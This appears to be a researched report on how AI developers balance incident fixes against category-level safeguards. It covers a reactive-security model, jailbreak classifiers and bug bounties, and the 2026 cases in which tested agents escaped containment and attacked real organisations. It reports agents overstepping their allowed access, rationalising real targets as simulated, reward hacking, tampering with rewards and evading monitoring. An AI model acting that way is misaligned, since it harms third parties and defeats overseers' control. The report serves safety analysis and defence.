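The other model measures how much a defender loses by having no foresight. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) represents a system as a network of states joined by routes. An attacker moves along the routes and collects a reward at each state it reaches, such as a database of card numbers. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes, and each unit spent on a route makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. Some routes need more of the budget than others for the same protection, just as a wide corridor needs more bricks than a narrow one for a wall of the same height.

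The model favors the attacker, who knows how the defender has divided the budget before choosing a route and doesn't have to behave rationally. The reactive defender doesn't know the rewards, and learns that a route exists only when someone attacks through it. The model compares this defender with a proactive one who knows the whole system but must choose a single division of the budget at the start.

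After each attack, the reactive defender multiplies the weight of every route the attacker used, then divides its budget in proportion to the weights. The multiplier shrinks towards one as attacks accumulate, so a single late attack doesn't overturn what the defender has learned. Suppose the defender knows three routes that are equally easy to defend, and attackers have used them three times, twice and once. With the settings in the paper, the next multiplier is about 1.56, and the routes receive 49, 31 and 20 percent of the budget. A defender that responded only to the latest attack might spend its whole budget on one route and leave the others open.

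Barth and colleagues prove that the attacker's average profit against this defender exceeds its profit against the best fixed defence by no more than

*B*√(log *E* / 2*T*) + *B*(log *E* + *m*)/*T*

where *B* is the budget, *E* is the number of routes, *T* is the number of attacks, and *m* is the average ease of defending a route. For ten routes with *m* = 1, the formula gives these limits:

| Attacks so far | Largest possible gap in average attacker profit, as a share of the budget |
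|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% |

They also compare the attacker's return, meaning its total reward divided by its total cost. Given enough attacks, the return against the reactive defender gets arbitrarily close to the return against the best fixed defence. If three of the ten routes lead in from outside, the proof needs about 7,000 attacks to guarantee that the return is at most twice as high, and about 212,000 to guarantee that it is within 10 percent. These are worst-case guarantees, and a reactive defender may catch up much sooner.

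A reactive defender can also do better than a proactive defender who is wrong about the attacker. Suppose there are ten identical routes and only one leads to anything valuable. A proactive defender who doesn't know which route matters spreads its budget evenly, so the attacker needs only a tenth of the effort it would have needed if the defender had known. The reactive defender finds the right route by watching where the attacks go. An AI team that divides its time evenly among ten speculative hazards could make the same mistake as the proactive defender.

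### Which AI failures fit the models

Both results depend on conditions that some AI failures meet and others don't.

| Condition | AI failures that fit | AI failures that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The defender survives each loss | An agent disrupts a test environment | An agent causes deaths or publishes medical records |
| Similar attacks recur | Users try variations of a familiar jailbreak | A new model has an ability that earlier models lacked |
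| The defender soon sees each attack | A connection attempt sets off an alert | A breach comes to light months later in a look-back review |
| The defender can move its effort cheaply | Engineers block an address or change a filter | Engineers have to retrain the model |
| Higher costs discourage the attacker | A criminal finds that misusing the model no longer pays | An agent keeps trying because its task is unfinished |
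| The defender bears the loss | A run fails and wastes the developer's computing time | An agent breaks into another company's systems |

The condition about costs is doubtful for agents in particular. Barth and colleagues measure the attacker's profit and return, not the defender's losses, and they imagine that a discouraged attacker will turn to another target or a legitimate business. An agent in training doesn't pay for its own computing, so making an escape take ten times as much work may only delay it, unless the run has a time limit or someone is watching.

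Frequent model releases also weaken the case for waiting. A developer that releases a new model every few months may never see 7,000 attacks of one kind on the same system, and what it learned from the last model may not apply to the next. Barth and colleagues say that a similar guarantee holds when the comparison is with a proactive defender who can revise its plan a fixed number of times. That allows for a more flexible proactive defender, but it doesn't make old attacks more relevant to a new model.

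Both models depend most on losses being repeated and survivable, and the allocation rule can't show whether they are. In the worked example, the rule would give the same answer if there were 50 unseen failures a year worth two units each, instead of one every two years worth 200. If failures are frequent, a team that waits will see one within about a week, lose two units, and know where to work. If they are rare, the team will wait two years on average and then lose 200 units at once, more than the criterion and fix A would have avoided in that time. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reactive methods are ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender gets no next round.

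Even where waiting makes sense, it does not justify narrow fixes. Barth and colleagues deliberately leave the contest over individual patches out of their model. Each route in the model stands for many vulnerabilities, and their examples of defensive spending include hiring consultants to find and fix a whole type of flaw in a web application. Böhme and Moore assume that a defence blocks its threat completely, so no variant can get past it. In both models, the defender learns from an attack where to spend, then spends on something much closer to a category-level criterion than to an incident fix.

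A team can learn from near misses without suffering the full loss. Barth and colleagues make no distinction between successful and unsuccessful attacks, so their defender learns as much from a blocked attempt as from a breach. If only one in 100 attempts at the rare, severe failure succeeds, a harmful failure every two years implies about 50 attempts a year, or roughly one a week. A team that records and investigates these attempts has a good chance of finding the route before an agent gets through. This approach fails if a more capable model succeeds at its first attempt, or if the monitors have the same blind spot as the controls.

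## Jailbreak defences built from single attacks and from written categories

Jailbreak defences provide the closest thing in AI safety to a direct comparison between reacting to incidents and covering a category in advance. Researchers have built and tested one defence based on a handful of observed attacks and another based on written rules about content. Both aim to stop a model from giving users forbidden help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Each relies on a classifier, a second model that screens the conversation and blocks what it classifies as harmful.

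### Learning from a few observed attacks

By late 2024 there was good reason to doubt that a developer could build a defence once and leave it alone. Attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest published defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore asked how well a developer could do by accepting that some attacks would succeed and learning quickly from each. Their best method works as follows:

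1. The developer notices a successful attack and keeps it as an example.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind the example, then writes similar attacks that ask for other kinds of harmful help. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The developer retrains the classifier on these copies, mixed with ordinary harmless questions.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that it doesn't simply refuse more of everything.

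The researchers tested this with a classifier that read only the user's prompt, using six kinds of attack against three models, including GPT-4o. After one example of each kind, the success rate fell by 99.6 percent on average for further attacks of the same kinds, and by 93.6 percent for altered versions of those attacks. Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly.

Most of the benefit came from the copies. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12 percent of familiar and altered attacks combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 percent when they used the full set of copies. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to match, also did well against the familiar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness against altered ones, as narrow patches tend to.

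The altered attacks were a fairly easy test, though. The researchers prepared them in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting an attack until it beat the new classifier. Every altered attack also used a strategy that the classifier had an example of, so the results don't show how it would handle a seventh strategy. And the method assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which may be the hardest part.

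Three of the five researchers then worked on the defence that Anthropic published about two months later, which started from written rules.

### Learning from written rules

In early experiments at Anthropic, training a model to resist the attacks that had beaten it did not reliably protect it in other settings, for example when an attack moved from ordinary text to code. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started instead from a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. It allows explanations of the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbids explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals.

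A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Other programs translate and rephrase them, and recast some in the style of known jailbreaks. The developer uses the results, along with a large stock of harmless text, to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier checks each answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The classifiers can block an attack the developer hasn't seen, although known attacks do contribute to the training data.

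The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon needs correct help at every step, so partial protection can be very useful. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues used the 60 percent figure in a similar calculation, but only as an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and aren't independent.

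They tested two systems, whose results are easily confused. The first was a prototype. In a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 each. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

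One report seemed to succeed at first because a fault in the software around the classifier let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. A team that tests only its classifier would miss a fault like that.

The second system needed less computing, was much less strict, and covered chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in automated tests, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model alone, compared with 4.4 percent with the classifiers. Some of those attempts used techniques kept out of the training data. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. That increase was too small to rule out chance, but it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

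Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The defence held for five days. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally it would have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and perhaps retrained the classifiers, so the result describes a category-level defence without incident response.

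### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that the first design handled badly. One scattered a harmful request among harmless material, and the other disguised the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced much of the weakness in both cases to the first design judging prompts and answers separately. They replaced its two classifiers with one that reads each answer alongside its prompt.

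This was safer but needed 50 percent more computing. To reduce that, they added a first check that needs little computing. It reads the protected model's internal activity and passes only suspicious conversations, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to the full classifier. The table compares the designs. A high-risk attack got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

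| Design | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing for the classifiers (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with the internal check first | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

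The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the final version at roughly 1 percent of what the model itself uses. The gain in safety is less certain, because it is inferred from testers finding only one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. If the final version were no better than the first design, they would find 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The test questions and bounty terms also changed between designs.

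The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percentage points published in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of the first design that refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. But bounty participants had found none for the two-stage version either, and experts working outside the bounty later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The two kinds of attack that prompted the redesign also made the model less accurate, which limits their use to an attacker. On difficult science questions, one attack cut accuracy from 74 percent to 32 percent and another cut it to 49 percent. The gap suggests that a better attack could reduce accuracy less.

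### What each approach covers

The two approaches cover different failure classes. Peng and colleagues' copies keep an attack's style but change what it asks for, so their classifier covers that style across many kinds of harm. Anthropic's classifiers use written rules that fix the kind of harm and vary the style, which lets them cover many ways of asking for the same thing. A classifier with rules only about chemical weapons gives no protection against a request for help with hacking, even if the jailbreak style is familiar.

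| | Observed attacks | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A way to notice successful attacks, an example of each kind, and a quick way to release updates | A decision about what to forbid, rules for both sides of the line, and a large stock of harmless text |
| Response to a new kind of attack | Begins once someone notices the attack and retrains the classifier | Immediate, if the classifier recognises the content |
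| Likely misses | Strategies with no example yet, and some altered attacks | Harms that the rules leave out, and content in disguise |
| Main costs | Harm done before the update, and new refusals with each patch | Design work, then refusals and computing on all traffic |

Peng and colleagues measured how many examples their method needed, not how long a response would take. Retraining a small classifier may be quick, but the developer also has to notice the attack, check the new classifier and release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, warns that continuous patching can make a model so cautious that it declines, for example, legitimate medical questions.

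Defences built from written rules refuse some harmless conversations even when nobody is attacking. In a service with a million harmless conversations a day, an extra refusal rate of 0.38 percent would turn away 3,800 of them, and 0.05 percent would turn away 500.

### Why the results don't share a scale

The headline reductions in attack success are hard to compare because they depend heavily on which attacks the testers chose. Peng and colleagues cut attack success more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on altered ones, while Anthropic cut it about 20-fold, from 86 to 4.4 percent. The 86 percent figure comes from a safety-trained model with no classifiers. When Anthropic tested a different set of attacks, sampled from its bounty, against the same kind of model, only about 14 percent succeeded, because many participants had watered down the question to get it through.

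The studies also used different models, topics and definitions of success. Most importantly, Peng and colleagues' attacks were fixed, while Anthropic's bounty participants could see what failed and try something else. A fair comparison would give both defences the same model, forbidden topics and refusal rate, then let the same people attack them for several months while the developer responded.

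Even that comparison would need to count the harm done before an update. Suppose a new attack would produce 100 harmful answers a day without a defence. A classifier trained on written rules that stops 95 percent of them from the start lets through 150 in a 30-day month. A reactive classifier that stops none for five days and 99.5 percent after that lets through about 510. To let through fewer than 150, its developer would have to update it within about 1.4 days.

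As in the previous section's models, waiting is acceptable only if each loss is survivable. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when one harmful answer can cause substantial harm. In that case, 150 harmful answers are also far too many.

### How deployed systems combine the two

Sharma and colleagues thought continued testing would probably reveal weaknesses in their classifiers, so they recommended also using rapid response and monitoring for new jailbreaks. Developers can use the same system to respond to an incident by adding new categories to the constitution and generating new training data from it.

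Bug bounties supply some of those incidents before an attacker does. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a programme that began in May 2025, in which invited participants attack the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums, if the jailbreaks draw out information about biological threats. For a team with few engineers, a bounty buys outside help with detection, but its own staff still have to judge each report and decide how widely to fix the problem. The 2026 redesign was a wide fix, since its developers changed what a classifier could see instead of training the old classifiers on the new attacks.

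Quick updates can be much cruder. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 had led to the ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block such requests, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but the classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that the new safeguards send some cybersecurity questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm there may give the user a worse answer instead of a refusal.

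Outside reports help only if someone acts on them. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's claim that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company wasn't answering emails about such faults. The researcher had described several ways around the chatbots' protections in July. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is true, the delay was far longer than the day and a half in the example above.

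## What OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did after the 2026 breaches

Jailbreak defences protect against people who misuse a model, but in July 2026 three organisations found that agents they were testing had acted against outsiders without being told to. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its past tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three breaches of real organisations' systems. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its hacking exercises had been targeting real people and organisations for about three days. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

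All three organisations did much more than close the gaps these incidents exposed. But they explained the breaches differently, and Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks.

### What each organisation changed

The table sorts the main steps. A correction, in the ISO sense, ends an incident without closing the gap behind it.

| Organisation | Date in 2026 | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
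| OpenAI | July to August | Paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools, and assessed jobs individually before they resumed | Class-level change |
| OpenAI | August | Strengthened isolation, tightened network limits and extended monitoring | Class-level change |
| OpenAI | 20 September | Shut down a training run by hand | Correction |
| OpenAI | Autumn | Replayed the July records to test its new monitoring | Incident fix (regression test) |
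| OpenAI | 9 November | Announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs | Class-level change |
| OpenAI | 18 November | Described safety reviews at each stage, and training without live internet access | Class-level change |
| Anthropic | April to May | Froze changes to its training environments and rechecked the ones it repaired | Class-level change, before the July discoveries |
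| Anthropic | August | Began correcting faulty settings that turned up in its own recent tests | Incident fix |
| Anthropic | August | Added monitors that block actions, and set rules for outside testers | Class-level change |
| Anthropic | By 9 September | Added tests modelled on its breaches to its pre-release checks | Incident fix (regression test) |
| AISI | 28 July | Stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour | Correction |
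| AISI | By 4 August | Worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the targeted project, to remove what the agents had left there | Correction |
| AISI | From August | Began building live monitoring and finer network controls for its hacking exercises | Class-level change |
| AISI | By 23 October | Stopped giving agents open internet access as standard in hacking tests | Class-level change |

Most of the rows are class-level changes, but the table doesn't show how much engineering time each step took.

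AISI's breach happened during hacking exercises, the only evaluations it had exempted from its fine-grained network controls. It had left these exercises open so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Closing an exception like this takes less design work than writing a new standard, because the controls already exist and engineers know how to run them.

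### Anthropic's look-back review

Anthropic's first search covered the 141,006 runs but missed the fourth breach, which occurred in January, because the company wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent for much of the work. Staff found the omission in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation.

Anthropic says the wider search of about 481 million records had two stages. A quick scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The scan reduced the number of records for this slower review about 50-fold, but it would have missed a breach that left none of the expected signs.

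All four breaches took place in exercises that one outside company had built for Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that an Israeli testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A developer that corrects the settings of its own exercise doesn't protect the supplier's other customers, so a useful definition of this failure class should cover more than one company. Meta's response partly addressed this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Meta said it would require independent verification that a test environment is isolated before an evaluation begins.

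The review also changed Anthropic's diagnosis. In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. By 9 September, it had rerun the models from points in the records, altering the evidence they saw, and no longer took those statements at face value. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. A team that accepted the July diagnosis would have repaired the test environments without trying to change the models' behaviour.

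### Reliance on one layer of defence

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If someone configured it wrongly, nothing else stood between the agent and the outside world. The company added three more layers for its own tests, and asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to adopt them too:

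- The instructions to the agent state which systems and actions are in scope. They say "you should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false.
- Testers verify that the environment is closed before every evaluation, and first have the model itself look for weaknesses under close human supervision.
- A monitor follows the run and can end it. In Anthropic's own version, the monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect and alerts a person.

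Testers must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since agents faced with an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.

Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If a containment check misses one escape in ten and a monitor also misses one in ten, both will miss only one in 100 if their misses are unrelated. Their misses are related when the reasoning that misleads the model also misleads the monitor, as it would have in the Mythos 5 breach. Monitors that blocked actions live caught the behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic ran those tests on incidents it had already studied.

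Written instructions also work better on some models than on others. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 more clues that its attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 attacked just as often after researchers told it that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Adding a line to the prompt takes little effort, so it is worth doing, but a team has to retest its effect on every new model.

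### Flaws in training

The new layers limit what a model can do. Anthropic also looked for reasons why its models had attempted the breaches. Reinforcement learning takes place in thousands of practice environments, and some have flaws that let a model collect the reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. A model that often succeeds this way may learn to look for shortcuts in general.

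By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for roughly a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass the new review before it returned to training. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Even after the freeze, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

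To test whether such flaws could produce behaviour like that in the breaches, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real practice environments known to be hackable. It then placed the model in simulated situations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated systems, including those of third parties. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat. Anthropic ran the hacking simulations on the same model before the extra training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

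The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that reward hacking can cause this behaviour, because the extra training was the only difference between the two versions. It is weaker evidence about what caused the summer's breaches, because every environment in the experiment was flawed, while most in ordinary training were not, and because another AI model invented the results of the agent's actions. The later investigation found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Examples of that reasoning appeared in training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on. They probably would have if the environments had rewarded it directly. Anthropic did find that adding practice environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

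### OpenAI's pauses, monitoring and stage-by-stage reviews

OpenAI started with its research environments. It paused the affected jobs, restored a more limited way for models to run code, and then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. Because the upgrades took a long time, OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work, Help Net Security reports. This reduced the risk that the response would delay the research meant to prevent further incidents.

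The company also monitored much more of its models' tool use. Business Today describes a layered system in which small classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can read the whole record to decide whether a person needs to intervene. By August the company required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

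After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system the company then built to stop research jobs. Each job gets an identification number, and whenever the job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. If a monitor or a person cancels the permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

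Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the control in the few systems that all research jobs use to run models, so that it also covers jobs nobody has written yet. Research teams write their own code and change it often, so a stop command inside that code could easily break. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request, which would halt research across the company. OpenAI also requires each research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, in line with the guidelines it published in September.

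On 18 November, OpenAI set out its approach to each stage of a model's life. During research, it relies heavily on containment. When employees begin using a model, they may connect it to the wider internet and the company's messages and code. Containment is then less effective, so OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and close monitoring. For public release, it adds protection against deliberate misuse by a very large number of people. The safety reviews between stages therefore have to cover different questions, because an agent that was safe in a sealed environment may not be safe with an employee's access.

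### AISI's separate security and alignment inquiries

AISI divided its investigation in two. In its security work, it assumed that a model might misbehave and studied how the environment could prevent harm regardless. In its alignment inquiry, which AISI (2026) described in October, it studied why the model had ignored its limits. This separation let AISI improve containment without waiting to explain the model's behaviour, and meant that good containment would not become a reason to stop looking for an explanation.

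For the alignment inquiry, researchers recreated the exercise in simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful and carried it out anyway. It also gave bad reasons for thinking that real targets were simulated, but it never wrongly argued that simulated targets were real, as a merely confused model would also have done.

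*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found similar but less prominent problems in models from other developers. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend in it that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning states that nothing is real. Under this recommendation, reviewers doing triage could not close a case just because the model thought it was in a simulation. Closing cases on that basis would have dismissed much of what Mythos 5 did.

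Anthropic studied the same incident separately. Kumari reports that when Anthropic reran it from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

### The costs disclosed

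| Resource | Organisation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy in a drive that began in April |
| Product work | Anthropic | Most new features paused during the same drive |
| Training | Anthropic | Higher-risk practice environments paused for several weeks after the July discoveries, some for longer |
| Training | OpenAI | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, then 11 days without training or evaluating the most capable models |
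| Computing | OpenAI | An estimated 20 percent more inference computing (the computing a model uses to produce output) where monitoring applies |

Anthropic says the drive involving the 150 engineers began in early April, before it knew of any of the breaches, although ITPro presents it as part of the response to them. The engineers returned to their old work only when their teams met strict criteria, which most teams had done by early summer. If the engineers averaged ten weeks each, the drive took 1,500 engineer-weeks, equivalent to more than three and a half years of work for a team of eight.

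That effort was broad and preventive, but it missed the failures that Anthropic found in July. The company was protecting its own systems, including its models and customers' data, while the breaches occurred in environments that a partner ran. Anthropic acknowledges that the work overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. The effort may well have prevented other losses, though nobody can count them. But a team can work hard to prevent a whole class of failures and still define that class wrongly. Asking where unreleased models were running with their safeguards off might have revealed the gap.

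If monitored runs made up half of a developer's inference, the 20 percent would raise the total by 10 percent. That is far more than the roughly 1 percent that Anthropic's latest jailbreak classifier adds, although OpenAI's system has to track an agent's actions over many steps as well as its text.

Lost training time is harder to value in money. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its September pause hurt it competitively. The company wants common safety standards partly so that developers who put safety first don't fall behind. Without them, each developer bears all the losses from its own pause, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders whose systems its agents might otherwise attack.

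### Whether the broader measures worked

Replaying the July records suggested that the expanded monitoring would have given OpenAI more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in. The September incident was less reassuring. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the automatic stop failed.

The September incident is the better test because OpenAI didn't know about it in advance. Monitoring worked well, but containment failed about a month after OpenAI had described stronger isolation, and the mechanism for stopping the run failed too. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that the failure caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", so the staff on duty had to decide whether to stop the run as well as deal with the faulty mechanism.

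Control Room takes 35 seconds to stop an agent once a person or monitoring system decides to intervene. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and, in the most serious cases, gives its teams up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep acting for about an hour even if everything worked as planned. Intervening within an hour would have been soon enough to stop the July attack, which took more than a day to reach Hugging Face. It might be too late for a faster agent, so the time allowed for the decision now matters much more than the speed of the switch.

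There is less evidence about the changes at Anthropic and AISI. Three months without a breach at Anthropic would be weak evidence of improvement. Its four breaches fell within about seven months, and at that rate it would have an 18 percent chance of going three months without one even if nothing had improved. Outside assessments may be more informative. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, with a focus on its largest reinforcement learning run.

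### The dispute over causes

According to the Axios report on the tens of thousands of incidents, security researchers agree that simple fixes would have prevented parts of the Hugging Face episode. Anthropic believes its own four breaches would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation protects a team only if every environment has it, so this view favours a broad standard with well-understood content over individual incident fixes. For the team with 40 test environments, it would mean spending the eight engineer-weeks on containment before researching new kinds of failure. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for industry-wide containment standards and for developers to isolate frontier models from outside networks at first.

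OpenAI puts more weight on how quickly its models' capabilities are growing. It says the Hugging Face incident showed that developers can't rely on isolation alone to contain a highly capable model, and that their ability to understand, align and secure models has to stay ahead of those capabilities. AISI's delay in reconsidering open internet access partly supports this. On this view, a criterion starts to go out of date as soon as a stronger model arrives, so a team has to reserve time for rechecks at every release. Rechecking 40 environments at half a day each would take four engineer-weeks. With four new models a year, that is 16 engineer-weeks unavailable for new work. The team would also put more resources into monitoring and ways to stop a run, because it would expect containment to fail sometimes.

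Anthropic's two newer models, though, took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated breach, so capability can't be the whole explanation. The result suggests that training matters too, which strengthens the case for repairing practice environments. These repairs could also protect customers whose agents run outside test environments, where a containment standard for tests has no effect. But the benefits are less certain than those of isolation, and a developer may not see them until its next model.

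California blamed OpenAI's management in a lawsuit filed in November. The state alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against these allegations. If the allegations are true, moving engineers between incident fixes and criteria would achieve little unless the people who enforce the criteria could also delay a model that managers wanted to release.

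The disagreement is partly due to differences between the incidents. Anthropic's agents had internet access by mistake and AISI's had it by design, so basic controls would probably have prevented both sets of breaches. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them, so growing capability is a stronger explanation in that case. Setting a containment standard early makes sense under either explanation. The dispute matters more for how a team uses its remaining time, which could go to extending the same controls to its partners and suppliers, retesting those controls against each new model, or changing how it trains the models.

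## What goes wrong when either kind of work takes all the capacity

After the 2026 breaches, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all did some of both kinds of work. Older industries know well the problems that come from doing only one. A team that spends all its engineering time on fixes leaves the causes of the next incidents in place. Known gaps can also stay open while a team works only on criteria.

### How repairs crowd out improvement

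Over about ten years, Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, carried out more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. They wanted to know why methods with a good record so often failed. Their explanation starts from a simple relationship, in which output equals the hours people work multiplied by what each hour produces. They call the second quantity capability. Time spent on improvement raises capability, but only after a delay, and capability wears away if nobody maintains it. Urgent work then drives out improvement in the following way:

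1. A machine breaks down, or output falls short of its target.
2. Managers press for more work. People give up breaks and stay late.
3. When they have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance, training and the search for causes.
4. Output rises at once, because capability has not yet had time to fall.
5. Capability wears away. More machines break down, and each hour produces less.
6. The shortfall returns, larger than before, and managers press again.

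In an assurance team, the equivalent of step 3 is putting off the containment standard to close this week's incidents. The team does close more of them, but months later it has to deal with escapes that the standard would have stopped, and it has even less time to write the standard.

Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The same cycle can also work in a team's favour, since fewer breakdowns leave more time to prevent more. But a team already in the trap has to get worse before it gets better, because it must take people off repairs while repairs are still piling up. Anthropic accepted a loss of this kind when it froze changes to its training environments in April 2026.

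Managers who demand more output tend to misread the result. Suppose a manager demands six more productive hours per person each week. People find two hours by cutting idle time and take the other four from improvement work. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that the staff had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure threefold. When capability falls months later, the manager is likely to think that people are slacking again.

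### Du Pont and the Lima refinery

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the best firms in its industry. Du Pont was spending 10 to 30 percent more for each dollar of plant value, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 percent lower. Years of cost-cutting can produce this result, because managers have to repair a broken pump, so they cut planned maintenance, and then more pumps break.

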